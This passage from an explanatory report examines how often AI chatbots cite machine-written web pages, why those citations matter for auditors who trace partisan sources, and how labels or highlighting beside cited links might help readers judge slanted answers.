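The Ballot Brief is also a machine-written source. *Synthetic Sources* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) measured how common such sources are by putting 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, classified 3,056 of these (16%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-written.

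The true share is probably higher. In a trial, Pangram identified all 200 human texts, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had exposed as machine-written. If it missed the same proportion of the machine-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 16% / (1 − 0.314), or 23%. This assumes that all 105 articles were machine-written, which Allaham and Diakopoulos couldn't confirm.

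Copilot had the highest rate, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because it matches its 765 detected pages divided by all the pages it cited, including those the researchers couldn't read. ChatGPT cited the most pages, nearly 15 per answer compared with seven or eight for the others.

A machine-written page isn't necessarily false or partisan. Some of the pages were on PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical papers, and others were on Reddit or the *Times of India*. But a reader might still want to know that a page was machine-written, because AI text can contain invented facts. If a chatbot cites a page that another model wrote, the reader may mistake a machine summary for a person's firsthand account. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the detected pages by hand and found that none disclosed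 the use of AI, so a reader who opened the link wouldn't have found out either.

### Citations as evidence for auditors

All of these audits depended on citations. If ChatGPT had recommended McCann without a link, nobody outside OpenAI could easily have traced the answer to a site with 16 stories about one candidate. Without citations, NewsGuard could not have counted partisan sites, and Allaham and Diakopoulos would have had no pages to test. Citations may help auditors more than readers, and readers can benefit from them without clicking on them.

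Most AI answers have only one reader, unlike a Wikipedia article, but many answers cite the same sites. Once a journalist has investigated a site such as the Ballot Brief and published a warning, the warning applies to every answer that cites the site, and an AI company can act on it for all its users at once.

This protection can arrive late. *The Alaska Independent* registered its website on 30 May 2026, and NewsGuard published its audit nearly four months later, on 25 September. NPR published its findings on 30 October, four days before the election. A new site can quickly replace an exposed one, especially if AI writes the articles. Auditors also have to know which sites to look for, and NPR's count covered only the network it knew about.

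Audits of this kind could also reward the wrong change. A company could reduce its partisan citations by ranking partisan sites lower, or by still using them but no longer linking to them. Either change would improve its audit results, but the second would leave the answers as slanted as before.

### Labels and other displays

A label beside each link could give readers some of the auditors' knowledge. NewsGuard's extension shows its reliability ratings this way. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral tested such labels, but Li and Aral's results for other displays give some idea of what to expect.

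Highlighting came closest. Some participants saw answers with orange over claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online, and green over claims with valid references. Others saw only the orange. Both versions lowered trust, but orange alone lowered it more. People who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the answers, so their doubt apparently didn't make them more curious.

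Li and Aral gave some participants Google's general explanation of how AI search works, which mentioned bias and misinterpretation among its weaknesses. On average, the explanation had no effect on trust. But it also praised the quality of Google's search results, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of a warning.

Changing where and how sources appear may not make people use more of them. In *Seeing to Think* (2026), participants wrote essays with a chatbot that displayed its sources in one of four ways. The chatbot showed each participant about 26 citations on average, and the essays averaged about 5.4 to 5.5 citations with every display.

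A test of labels should measure whether readers can tell a slanted answer from a balanced one, since labels that only make people suspicious of everything would also lower trust. Suppose that, without labels, 30% of readers call a slanted answer slanted and 10% say the same of a balanced one, a gap of 20 points. If labels raise these figures to 60% and 40%, the gap is still 20 points and readers are no better at telling the two apart. If labels raise them to 60% and 15% instead, the gap grows to 45 points and the labels have helped.

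The content of the label matters too. A quality rating would raise disputes about whether the raters can be trusted, whereas ownership is a matter of fact. A chatbot could have labelled *The Alaska Independent* with its publisher's name once the *Juneau Independent* had reported who published it. An ownership label for the *Kalamazoo Beacon* could only have read "publisher unknown". A label reading "16 articles, all about one candidate" would have been more useful, and software could produce it without judging anyone's politics.

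Even perfect labels describe only the sources that an answer cites, so a reader can't tell from them whether the model looked for opposing evidence. If the system also displayed its search queries, a reader could check this without opening any pages.
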